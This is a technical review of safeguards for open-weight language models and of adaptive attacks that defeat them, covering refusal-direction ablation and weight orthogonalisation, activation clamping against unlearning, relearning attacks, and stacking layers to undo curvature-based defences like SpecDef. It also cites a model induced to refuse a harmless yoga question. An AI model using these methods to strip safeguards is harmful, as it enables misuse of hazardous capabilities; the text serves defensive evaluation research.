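# Predicting Attacks on Safeguarded Language Models from Their Internals

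## What open-weight safeguards are and what an adaptive attack is

Anyone can download, run and change the parameters of an open-weight language model, which are the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Developers who release such models often build in a safeguard, a change that makes the model refuse to give harmful help or unable to give it. Some people who want to undo the safeguard try standard methods until one succeeds. Others first examine the model's internals to work out what the safeguard changed, then target that change. Researchers have only begun to test whether examining the internals helps enough for a developer to learn, before release, how a safeguard will fail.

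### Why open weights change the problem

A company that serves a model over the internet keeps the weights on its own machines. It can filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse, and withdraw a version that turns out badly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that most of these controls are lost once the weights are released. Anyone who runs the model can switch off a filter that came with it, no central party sees what users do, and nobody can recall the copies. The paper compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had over 3 million monthly downloads when the paper was written.

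Any remaining protection must therefore be in the weights, which the attacker has. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by when they act. Some are applied while a customer is retraining the model and others repair it afterwards, but both require a provider who controls the retraining. For open-weight models, only defences the developer built in before release are available.

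Tampering means altering a model's weights or internal activations rather than its prompt. Some closed models are also exposed to it, because some companies sell retraining as a service. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites a case in which retraining GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for under $0.20, undid its safety training. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) treats direct access to weights and activations as a threat specific to open-weight models. Developers seldom report testing for this threat. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published adversarial retraining tests done before release.

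*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker with full access to the weights but a limited computing budget, on the grounds that someone able to spend a large fraction of the original training cost could train an unsafeguarded model from scratch. It considers only attackers who retrain the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, objects that this is too narrow, because people who host a model themselves can manipulate prompts or internal representations with far less computation and without changing the weights. The objection seems right, and the wider threat model is more useful. In it, the attacker has the weights, can read and change every activation, and knows how the safeguard works.

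Such an attacker still has to spend time and money on retraining and end up with a model that works. Casper and colleagues accept that enough retraining undoes any safeguard, so a defence can only make the job onerous. They are unsure that even this is achievable, because thousands of retraining steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. To ensure that the attacked model still works, Hossain and colleagues score an attack only if general ability, measured on a standard exam, falls by no more than 10% in relative terms. When they dropped that condition, some models complied with harmful requests but had lost much of the competence that would make compliance dangerous.

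### The inside of a language model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a vector, typically thousands of numbers long. Every layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, and its values for a particular input are its activations.

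A direction is a unit vector r in that space. The dot product of an activation h with r gives the activation's component along r, and much interpretability research treats such components as readings of how strongly the model represents something. The usual way to find a candidate direction is difference in means. The researcher runs two sets of prompts through the model, for instance harmful and harmless requests, averages the activations of each set at some layer to get m₁ and m₂, and takes

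r = (m₁ − m₂) / ‖m₁ − m₂‖.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, look for refusal in this way. The calculation always returns a direction, even if the model doesn't use it. If the harmful prompts are longer or ruder than the harmless ones, for example, the direction may reflect that difference instead of refusal. Testing whether r matters requires an intervention. Direction ablation subtracts the component along r, replacing h with h − (h·r)r, and the experimenter then checks how the model's behavior changes. Clamping is a milder intervention that holds an activation, its length or one of its components at or below a chosen value.

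Fine-tuning instead changes the weights by continuing training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. At each step, the training algorithm computes a loss, a number that is high when the model predicts the desired text badly. It then computes the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Low-rank fine-tuning trains far fewer numbers. It leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, to add to it. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 correction takes 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Developers can use low-rank fine-tuning to install a safeguard, and attackers can use the same method to remove one.

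### Refusal training, unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Most released chat models have had refusal training, in which the developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for preferring the refusal to the harmful answer. This training doesn't remove what the model learned from its original training text. As Kuo and colleagues point out, an attacker's fine-tuning therefore often doesn't need to teach the model anything new. It removes the refusal, and the model answers from what it already knew. Tamirisa and colleagues describe refusal safeguards breaking down after a handful of fine-tuning steps.

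Unlearning tries to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. The developer trains the model to do badly in a hazardous field while keeping its performance elsewhere, either by raising the loss on texts from that field or, as in the method RMU, by disrupting the activations those texts produce. Hossain and colleagues distinguish safeguards based on refusal from those based on ignorance, and unlearning is meant to be the second kind. The standard test is a relearning attack, which briefly fine-tunes the model to see if the lost knowledge comes back. Casper and colleagues report that leading unlearning methods have consistently failed this test within dozens of steps. A truly ignorant model should need longer, so it is doubtful that unlearning makes models ignorant.

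These failures led researchers to try to build safeguards that last. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) states that such a safeguard should withstand an adversary who modifies the weights. Two methods recur in this literature and work on quite different principles.

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), from Tamirisa and colleagues, rehearses the attack during training. The developer starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard. In each round the training program copies the current weights θ, runs a short simulated fine-tuning attack on the copy, and measures how unsafe the attacked copy has become. It then updates the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The objective is to choose θ to minimise

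λ₁ · E[ T(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · R(θ),

where the expectation E runs over a set of simulated attacks, T is the tamper-resistance loss on the attacked model, and the λs set the balance. R protects ordinary ability. It adds the usual language-modelling loss on harmless text to the squared distance between the model's residual stream on that text and the residual stream of the starting model. Differentiating through a whole fine-tuning run would be very expensive, so the method treats the attack as a fixed shift added to θ and applies the gradient found at the attacked weights directly to the original ones.

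The choice of T strongly affects the results. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to maximise the attacker's loss, it learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack but stay low afterwards, so the attacker only had to continue past those steps. For hazardous knowledge, they got better results by maximising entropy, which pushed the attacked model towards spreading its predictions evenly over all possible tokens throughout the simulated attack.

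SEAM, the method of Wang and colleagues, does not try to stop harmful fine-tuning from working. It tries to make it ruin the model. Let g₁ be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g₂ the gradient on benign ones. SEAM minimises

U(θ) + α · P(θ) + β · cos(g₁, g₂),

where U is an unlearning term that pushes the model away from harmful answers, P trains it to refuse the same requests, and the cosine measures how far the two gradients agree. To a first approximation, an attacker's step of size η along −g₁ changes the benign loss by −η(g₁·g₂). If the gradients point in opposite directions the product is negative, the benign loss rises, and each step towards harmful answers damages everything else. Training on a cosine between gradients needs second derivatives, which are out of reach for large models, so Wang and colleagues estimate them by nudging the parameters slightly and recomputing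 the gradients. The formula fixes the angle only at the released weights. Further away the trap might loosen, though in their own experiments gentle attacks gained little harmfulness and intense ones made the model collapse.

Both objectives model an attacker who follows a gradient computed on harmful data. Neither accounts for an attacker who edits activations without training, and Kuo and colleagues found that such edits get past both methods. Papers that introduce defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but Casper and colleagues report that the best result in independent tests was around several hundred steps. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* cautions against relying too heavily on such methods in their current state.

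### How researchers score a safeguard

Researchers commonly measure hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge closely related to the dangerous material, but not the dangerous material itself. Guessing scores 25%, so a safeguarded model that scores near 25% shows no knowledge on this test, though it may still have some. Researchers check general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects.

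The quantity of interest is usually the recovered share: of the score that the safeguard removed, how much does an intervention bring back?

recovered share = (score after the attack − safeguarded score) / (original score − safeguarded score)

In Tamirisa and colleagues' biosecurity tests of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the original model scored 70.5%. RMU lowered the score to 31.2%, but fine-tuning attacks raised it to an average of 64.9%, recovering 86% of the loss. TAR lowered the score to 28.1%, and attacks raised it to an average of 35.2%, recovering 17%. TAR also reduced general accuracy by an average of 10.6 points across the three hazardous fields, which is a large loss. The post-attack scores are averages over as many as 26 attacks, but a real attacker needs only the best one. Tamirisa and colleagues also report that TAR's resistance varied when the attacker fine-tuned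 only a small set of parameters or chose some learning rates unlike those used in TAR's training.

The measure for refusal is attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Kuo and colleagues give each request and reply to another language model, which judges whether the reply is harmful, yes or no. They count an attack on a request as successful if any of several variants of the intervention works, and they acknowledge that this can overstate the strength of a single attack. Hossain and colleagues use a graded score from 0 to 1 that also accounts for how specific and convincing the reply is. In their tests of 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defences, the worst attack raised every model's score above 0.74 and left general ability mostly intact.

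### Where adaptive attacks come from

The idea that an attacker should study the particular defence comes from research on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image that the classifier gets wrong because it has been altered, though so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Attackers find such images using gradients, as in training, but adjust the pixels instead of the weights. By 2018, many published defences seemed to stop these attacks.

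*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven appeared strong because they made the gradient useless to attackers, but the classifier itself was about as fragile as before. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

Athalye and colleagues' attack on a defence called thermometer encoding is a good example. The defence replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros marking which thresholds the value exceeds. Because this encoding changes in steps, it has no usable gradient. Combined with training on adversarial examples, the defence reportedly kept 80% accuracy against an attacker with full access to the network. But in the defence's original evaluation, adversarial images built on a different model, without access to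 the defended one, cut accuracy to 67%. An attacker with less information should not do better, so this result suggested that the steps were making the gradient misleading. Athalye and colleagues kept the steps when running the classifier but replaced them with a smooth function when computing the gradient. Accuracy dropped to 30%, below the roughly 50% that the same kind of training reaches without the encoding.

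They listed five such symptoms, including a one-step attack beating a many-step attack, and random search finding adversarial images when gradient-based attacks find none. Each cause had a matching repair, so an attacker could use the symptoms to work out what to change. For example, if the defence adds randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Against one randomised defence, this reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

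"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works and limited only by the threat model. It also argues that artificially capping an attacker's computing power is not meaningful. This is in tension with tamper-resistant training, which aims to increase the computing power an attacker needs. A cap can be justified if it reflects a real alternative, such as the computing power needed to train a new model, but the objection still applies to a limit of a few hundred steps chosen for convenience.

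By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen of these defences and circumvented every one. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that worked on a previous defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were mostly simpler than those the defenders had tried, often because one or two components of a complicated defence accounted for most of its effect. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate the design of adaptive attacks.

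*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) found that researchers were treating the five signs as a sufficient test, although some defences with useless gradients do not show them. Seeing a sign is a good reason to suspect a defence, but the absence of signs is only weak evidence that the defence works. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes new defences being broken by adaptive attacks. It names adversarial training as the lasting exception, but says that it reduces ordinary accuracy and scales poorly to large models.

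### What counts as a prediction

Researchers on image classifiers mostly identify symptoms from how attacks behave. With an open-weight language model, they can also measure the internals directly, which gives them much more evidence but also many more ways to fool themselves. A safeguarded model differs from its original in millions of numbers, so once an attack has succeeded, researchers can usually find some internal difference that seems to explain it.

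A stricter standard is therefore necessary. To count as predicting an attack, an internal analysis must come before it and specify which direction or weights to change and how. It should also state what the intervention will recover and how much general ability the model will lose. A hypothetical example is a prediction that removing one stated direction will restore at least half of the lost WMDP accuracy while lowering MMLU by less than two points. The result also has to beat a control.

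The simplest control removes a random direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction captures on average 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so removing it should change almost nothing, and the control is easy to beat. Beating it shows only that the chosen direction is special in some way, though failing to beat it would be strong evidence against the analysis. A harder test compares the intervention with a generic attack, such as plain fine-tuning, that uses the same resources, to see whether the analysis helped the attacker. Any control must get as many attempts as the real intervention. If the attacker can try dozens of variants and keep the best for each request, the control must do the same with dozens of random directions.

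Explaining a successful attack afterwards is different from predicting it. An explanation can show a developer what to repair, and it may suggest a rule to try on the next model, which would count as a prediction if the rule stayed fixed. But it cannot establish that the analysis would have picked out the right attack from all the plausible ones beforehand. Thermometer encoding falls between explanation and prediction. The symptom was published before the attack and indicated what to change, but nobody had estimated how far accuracy would fall.

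Tramèr and colleagues provide a precedent for the stricter practice. They wrote down their initial hypotheses about each defence, tested them, and reported the steps in the order they took them, without revising the account afterwards. They did so partly because earlier papers tended to report only the attack that worked. Reporting failures matters just as much for internal analysis, because a method that predicted three successful attacks is much less accurate than it appears if it also predicted thirty that failed.

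## What theory says about the cost of undoing a safeguard

If a safeguard works through one direction, an oversized activation or a small weight change, a researcher can calculate how large a modification is needed to undo it before anyone attempts the attack. It is harder to work out whether an attacker could find that modification. Several papers from 2026 try to answer this for attackers who fine-tune, but their results rest on assumptions that a real attacker can sometimes break.

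### Removing one direction

Suppose refusal depends on a single direction r. Ablating it turns each activation h into h′ = h − r(r·h). For example, if h = (2, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8), then r·h = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so ablation subtracts 2r = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of h′ with r is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so ablation has removed everything along r without changing the part of h at right angles to it. In a model 4,096 dimensions wide, ablation removes only one of those dimensions. This is a reason to expect little damage to other abilities, but only if they make little use of r.

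An attacker can get the same result by editing the weights once, as Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) show in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Suppose the stream holds x, and a matrix W with input t adds Wt to it. Ablating the sum gives

(x + Wt) − r(r·(x + Wt)) = [x − r(r·x)] + (W − r rᵀW)t.

If x already has no component along r, the square bracket is x, and running the model normally with W′ = W − r rᵀW is equivalent to ablation. This condition requires making the same edit to every matrix that writes to the residual stream, including the one that turns tokens into vectors, and to any bias terms. A single unedited matrix could put the component back, and later layers would read it.

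The correction r rᵀW has rank one. It changes nearly every entry of W, but the attacker needs to find only r, which has 4,096 numbers in a model of width 4,096, because they can compute rᵀW from the weights they already have. The same r works for all the matrices. To find it, Arditi and colleagues computed one candidate for each layer and each token position after the request, then tested them all on held-out prompts. This took only about an hour for their largest models, which had around 70 billion parameters.

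The algebra does not determine how much general ability a model loses through ablation, so the loss has to be measured. Difference in means finds the gap between two averages, and zero need not be a normal value for either of them. If harmless requests had an average component of 3 along r and harmful ones 5, setting both to 0 would take both outside the range that occurred in training, which may or may not affect the model's general ability.

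### Clamping an oversized activation

Some unlearning methods seem to work by adding something to the model's activations that is large enough to obscure hazardous content. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes RMU as training activations on hazardous text towards c·u, where u is a random vector and c is a constant that sets the size. If the safeguarded activations turn out to be unusually long, the obvious way to try to undo the safeguard is to shorten them.

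In most current models, shortening the whole vector makes almost no difference to the next layer, because each layer normalises its input before using it. A common version, root-mean-square normalisation, computes

N(h) = g ∘ h / (‖h‖ / √d),

where d is the number of dimensions, g is a learned list of gains and ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication. If an attacker replaces h with half of h, the numerator and denominator both halve and the result is the same (apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero).

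Unlike rescaling, clamping one component changes the vector's direction. Suppose h = (3, 100), where the first coordinate carries useful content and the second carries the safeguard's disturbance. If we ignore the gains and normalise by dividing by length, the next layer receives (0.03, 1.00). Rescaling h to length 5 gives (0.15, 5.00), which normalises to the same vector. Clamping the second coordinate at 4 gives (3, 4), which normalises to (0.6, 0.8), so the useful content the layer receives is twenty times as strong.

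Rescaling has some effect because each layer adds its output to the unnormalised stream, so a shorter stream gives later outputs more relative weight. If the next layer adds (1, 0), the original activation becomes (4, 100), and the first coordinate is 4% of the length. The rescaled activation becomes (1.15, 5.00), and the first coordinate is 22%. Limiting the overall norm might therefore help somewhat over several layers, but it can't separate the old content from the disturbance. If one direction is responsible, clamping it should recover much more than rescaling.

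Both predictions assume that unlearning left the content in place. If unlearning had reduced the 3 to 0, clamping would produce an activation of ordinary size with nothing useful in it. A fixed edit to the matrices that write to the stream also cannot reproduce clamping exactly, because a rule such as "lower the component to 4 if it exceeds 4" treats large and small activations differently. The attacker has to change the program that runs the model, which is not hard for someone who hosts it.

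### Counting the numbers in a low-rank repair

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. It typically adds a minimal "wrapper" over them, and further fine-tuning can quickly bring the hidden capability back. If safeguards are wrappers, removing one may take as small a change as installing it did.

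A rank-r correction BA to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 8,192r numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the whole matrix. That is 0.05% of the full count at rank 1 and about 3% at rank 64. At rank 2,048, the two factors together have as many numbers as the whole matrix.

If the safeguarded matrix is W₀ + BA, subtracting BA restores W₀ exactly. An attacker can therefore undo the safeguard with an edit of rank at most r, specified by 8,192r numbers. A smaller edit might be enough, because the attacker only needs to restore the old behaviour, not the old weights. For example, a rank-one edit could undo a rank-16 safeguard that acts through a single direction.

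Even if a short repair exists, an attacker may not be able to find it. Someone who downloads the model has only the sum W₀ + BA, and infinitely many pairs of W₀ and BA give the same sum. (If the developer also released the original model, the attacker could subtract to get BA, but could also just use the original model.) In the refusal case, r was easy to find because there was a good search method, averaging activations over two sets of prompts, and not because r is short. When nobody knows how to calculate a repair directly, the usual search method is fine-tuning, so the effort required depends on which repairs gradient descent can reach and how fast.

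### Weights that the attacker's data leaves silent

A linear layer computes yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ, where xⱼ is the activation on input channel j. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss L for one weight is

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂L/∂yᵢ) · xⱼ.

If the error signal ∂L/∂yᵢ is 0.5 and the two inputs are 2 and 0, the two weights have gradients of 1 and 0. If a channel is zero on all of the attacker's data, every weight that multiplies it has a gradient of zero, so plain gradient descent never changes those weights.

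Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, apply this to unlearning. If a developer edits weights whose channels are active on the forgotten material and inactive on everything else, an attacker who fine-tunes only on other text cannot reverse the edit. A researcher can check this condition before release by recording which channels are active on which text. Chen and colleagues turned the check into a score, FRAG, which ranked unlearned models by robustness better than the distance their weights had moved.

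They describe the argument as local and first-order, meaning it holds for small steps near the released weights. As fine-tuning changes earlier layers, a silent channel can become active. Few channels are truly silent to begin with. Chen and colleagues note that nearly every weight matters a little for both kinds of text, so their score uses a ratio of activations. This matters because Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so a weight with tiny but consistent gradients can move about as fast as one with large gradients. Even if the edited weights never move, other weights may learn to do the same job.

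The argument also weakens if the attacker has some of the forgotten material, since that reactivates the channels. Chen and colleagues tested this with a pruning method that zeroes the weights that matter mainly for forgotten text. They used TOFU, a benchmark of fictitious material, and measured how readily the model could still reproduce what it had unlearned. In Llama models of one and three billion parameters, fine-tuning on retained text raised this measure by 0.034. A mixture of forgotten and retained text raised it by 0.102, which is consistent with the argument. But forgotten text alone raised it by only 0.039. If reactivating the channels explained the full effect, forgotten text alone should have done much better, so something else about the mixture must help.

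### Why relearning is fast along some directions

Xiao and colleagues applied similar reasoning to directions in activation space. They ran principal component analysis on Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the text to be forgotten. This method finds perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The variance along vₖ is σₖ². A few dominant components accounted for nearly all the variance, and many minor components accounted for the rest.

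Let hₒ be an activation before unlearning, hᵤ the same activation afterwards, and hᵣ its value after a relearning attack. Xiao and colleagues define a recovery ratio for each direction:

recovery ratioₖ = (hᵤ − hᵣ)·vₖ / (hᵤ − hₒ)·vₖ.

This ratio is the recovered share, computed for one component of an activation instead of a test score. A ratio of 1 means that relearning has fully reversed the change along vₖ. They found that unlearning had mostly moved the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Minor components recovered much less.

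They offer two theorems to explain the pattern:

average of ((hᵤ − hₒ)·vₖ)² ∝ σₖ² + a small noise term

recovery ratioₖ ≈ 1 − exp(−cσₖ²T)

Here T is the number of relearning steps and c is a positive constant. Suppose cσₖ² is 0.1 for a dominant component and 0.001 for a minor one. Under the second formula, the dominant component has recovered 99% after 50 steps and the minor one 5%. The dominant component takes 23 steps to reach 90%, and the minor one takes about 2,300.

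The derivation of the first theorem assumes that activations change in proportion to small changes in the parameters (a linearisation). It also assumes that a training step on one example shifts the activations on all examples in the same way, by a multiple of that example's error signal. For a loss that pulls h towards an unrelated target t, the error signal is h − t, which varies most where h varies most. Training therefore changes h most along its dominant components.

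Linearisation is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Xiao and colleagues defend it as a fair approximation while training stays short and gentle, but their defence doesn't cover long or aggressive fine-tuning. The derivation also assumes that the target adds little variance of its own. RMU's target, c·u, contributes a term of size c² along u, which isn't obviously small when c is large, so the theorem may fit worst for the methods that produce the largest activations. For losses defined on the model's output instead of its activations, the derivation also assumes that the output layers roughly preserve the principal directions. Xiao and colleagues support this assumption with a plausibility argument about well-trained models and with measurements.

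The second theorem also assumes shared eigenstructure, meaning that the attacker's texts vary along the same dominant directions as the forgotten texts. This is reasonable if the attacker has closely related documents. The formula does not apply if the attacker fine-tunes on unrelated text, because the variances that set the speeds would belong to different directions.

The proof also has a gap. It shows that the error signal is larger along dominant components, but then states the exponential with rate cσₖ² without deriving it. Under the same simplification that every step shifts all activations alike, a loss that pulled each activation back to its original value would restore every component at the same speed. The dependence on σₖ² must come from somewhere else, probably from how real gradients depend on the inputs. It seems better to treat the formula as a hypothesis that fits the measurements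 than as a result that explains them.

Xiao and colleagues go further and argue that attackers could not recover minor components even with unlimited steps, because these components hold details peculiar to each text, so the gradients from different texts cancel when training averages them. They estimate the ratio of signal to noise as √(Bρ/(1−ρ)), where B is the number of texts in each batch and ρ is the fraction of the variance that related texts share. By that formula, though, the attacker can raise the ratio by using larger batches. With ρ = 0.01, a batch of 16 gives a ratio of 0.4, and a batch of 1,600 gives 4. Recovery is impossible only if ρ is exactly zero and the attacker lacks the forgotten texts. Their experiments meet the second condition, because the attacker trains on 80% of the forgotten set and the test uses the other 20%.

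The practical evidence is more encouraging than the proof. A defence that kept unlearning away from the dominant components resisted relearning better than versions that avoided the same number of middle-ranked or randomly chosen components.

### The limits of slowing an attacker down

A developer could also accept that the knowledge is still in the weights and try to make every route back to it slow. Tran and Woo (2026) take this approach in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*. They define the delay as the excess loss added up over the whole course of relearning. For a convex (bowl-shaped) loss and plain gradient descent, they prove

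0 ≤ delay ≤ (λ₁/λ_d) × (starting loss − lowest loss),

where λ₁ and λ_d are the largest and smallest curvatures of the loss. Curvature measures how quickly the slope changes, and the ratio λ₁/λ_d is the condition number. Raising it raises the ceiling on the delay, but the floor stays at zero, so the theorem guarantees no delay at all. Take a bowl with curvatures of 1,000 and 1 and a step size of 1/1,000. If the model has only to move in the steep direction, it arrives in one step. If it has to move in the flat one, its error shrinks by 0.1% per step, and the delay is about 500 times the starting excess loss. The condition number is 1,000 in both cases. Language models don't have convex losses either, so the bound is at best a guide to what to try.

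Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, ask how far any such defence can go. Their starting point is that steep curvature forces small steps. For Nesterov's method, the best possible method of its kind on smooth convex problems, the number of steps that guarantees a loss within ε of the minimum is

√(2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε) − 1,

where θ₀ and θ* are the starting and final weights and L is at least as large as the greatest curvature. A developer might lengthen training by trapping the model in a bad local minimum, by moving it far from the attacker's goal or by increasing L. Rosati and colleagues reject the first two on the strength of earlier research, which found such minima rare and hard to locate and found that attempts to increase the distance had failed. They concentrate on L.

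The curvature depends on the singular values of the weight matrices, which measure how much each matrix stretches its inputs. SpecDef, their own defence, multiplies a few large singular values by a factor α and inserts an extra layer that cancels the effect on the output. For example, take a model with one weight, y = wx, where w = 2 and x = 1. If the loss is half the squared difference between y and its target, the curvature with respect to w is x² = 1. Now write the same function as y = abx, with a = 0.001 and b = 2,000. The output is the same, but the curvature with respect to a is (bx)² = 4 million. Any learning rate small enough for stable updates to a is then millions of times too small for ordinary weights elsewhere in the model.

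In tests with Llama-3.1-8B, ten earlier defences each let the model relearn biosecurity knowledge at one or more learning rates, usually within about a hundred steps. SpecDef with α = 10,000 made training diverge at every rate tested and left the model's general ability before the attack about the same. Rosati and colleagues count a collapsed model as a successful defence, which is fair if the attacker wants a working model. But SpecDef blocks all fine-tuning, including fine-tuning by harmless customers. Small values of α can speed up an attack, because the gradients grow before training becomes unstable.

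An attacker who notices SpecDef's inserted layers can undo the defence by multiplying each pair of adjacent matrices back together, as Rosati and colleagues admit. Their more general result covers defences that hide the change better. They prove that, if the data and the network's other components have bounded effects, only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit while preserving the model's function. They also bound the number of layers needed to undo the increase. If the largest singular value in a network of n layers is M, an attacker can reduce this maximum to M^(1/k) by adding at most (k − 1)·n linear layers. With k = 3, for example, a layer that stretches its input by up to a factor of one million can be replaced by three layers that each stretch it by up to a factor of 100.

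The bound favors the attacker because it grows only logarithmically with M. If training tolerates stretches up to m, the attacker needs roughly k = log M / log m layers, so each time the defender multiplies M by a thousand, the attacker only has to add a fixed number of layers.

Rosati and colleagues tested the bound on a version of Llama-3.1-8B with biosecurity knowledge unlearned and one layer deformed. Without the deformation, relearning to about 60% accuracy took 80 steps. In the table below, the number in brackets is α^(1/k), the multiplier that remains in each layer after the attacker spreads it out.

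| Layers added | α = 100,000 | α = 1 million | α = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | diverged (100,000) | diverged (1 million) | diverged (1 billion) |
| 1 | 130 steps (316) | diverged (1,000) | diverged (31,623) |
| 2 | 80 steps (46) | 100 steps (100) | diverged (1,000) |
| 3 | 30 steps (18) | 30 steps (32) | 30 steps (178) |

Relearning succeeded whenever the remaining multiplier was 316 or less and failed whenever it was 1,000 or more. One threshold fits every cell, which is unusually tidy. It would count as a prediction if someone fixed the threshold and applied it to a new model, but the threshold would probably have to change. When Rosati and colleagues deformed all the layers of a smaller model, SmolLM2-360M, the moderate stretches left in each layer multiplied together and the attacker had to add more parameters. Undoing α = 100,000 took about four times as many parameters as the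 defended model had, and α = 10 million took about ten times as many. Memory use and training time grew less than the second figure suggests, from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds per step.

Rosati and colleagues conclude that any method that slows convergence on unsafe objectives is open to this attack. Their theorems support a narrower claim, about methods that preserve the model's function and slow training through the singular values of its weights. Their case against the other two routes relies on past failures. The result wouldn't cover a defence that really removed knowledge, because adding layers restores the speed of training but not the missing content. The bound also assumes an attacker who understands the defence and has the resources to use the larger model, but who couldn't train a new model from scratch or distil one. A fourfold increase may be enough to deter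 an unskilled attacker with one small graphics card.

### When the knowledge is missing, and when no training is needed

Even removing the knowledge does not guarantee a long recovery. *Deep Ignorance* tests the most direct way to remove it, which is to filter hazardous texts out of the original training data. In Rosati and colleagues' comparison, a filtered model took 126 steps to pass 60% at the highest learning rate, and a model defended with TAR took 66, though the two models had different origins.

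*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes the explanation. It examines whether the mutual information between the released weights and the hazardous data (roughly, how much one reveals about the other) can set a minimum on recovery time. If a hazardous dataset is drawn independently of a model's training data, the weights have zero mutual information with it. But the model may still have general knowledge that transfers, and its weights may be easy or hard to train for unrelated reasons. The paper reports that changing an unfiltered model's parameterisation can reproduce the filtered model's apparent resistance with little effort. If that holds up, the filtered model's slow relearning is poor evidence that it lacks the hazardous knowledge, and someone who undid the parameterisation might find little resistance left.

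The fine-tuning results all measure how many training steps an attack takes, but the activation edits that Kuo and colleagues used against TAR and SEAM require no training. These edits should also work against SpecDef. By design, SpecDef leaves the model's function unchanged, so a direction that controlled refusal before the deformation should still control it afterwards, and ablating that direction requires no fine-tuning.

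## Refusal that depends on one direction

Kuo and colleagues got past TAR and SEAM with direction ablation, which Arditi and colleagues had developed in 2024 on chat models with only ordinary refusal training. They did not have to study TAR or SEAM to find this attack. If the finding that refusal depends on one direction carries over to models hardened against fine-tuning, a developer could have used it to predict the failure before release.

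### How Arditi and colleagues found the direction

The 2024 study covered 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Some had learned to refuse from example replies, and others from preference training, which rewards a model for the better of two replies. The finding therefore doesn't depend on a single training method.

Arditi and colleagues computed candidate directions for each model from just over a hundred harmful requests and as many harmless ones. They then tested the candidates on held-out requests and kept the one that did best at stopping refusals when ablated, causing refusals when added, and otherwise changing the model's output little. The choice therefore depended on how the model behaved under each edit as well as on its activations. But the final tests used new requests, so the selection alone can't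 explain the results.

To test whether refusal depends on the direction, they ablated it at every layer and token position and gave each model 100 harmful requests. The unedited models refused nearly all of these requests. Ablation nearly eliminated refusal, and a separate model trained to detect harmful content classified many of the new replies as unsafe. To test whether the direction is enough to cause refusal, they added it at a single layer while the models answered 100 harmless requests. The models began refusing these too. For example, one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

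Llama 2 evidently still refuses some harmful requests without the direction when its system prompt (standing instructions placed before every conversation) calls for it, so the direction is not necessary for all refusal. On 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, ablating the direction gave the 70-billion-parameter model an attack success rate of 62.9% without a system prompt, but only 4.4% with the developer's default one. The rate for the smallest Llama 2 model fell from 79.9% to 22.6%, while the rates for Qwen models hardly changed. The higher figures are the ones that matter for security, because someone who hosts the model can leave out the system prompt.

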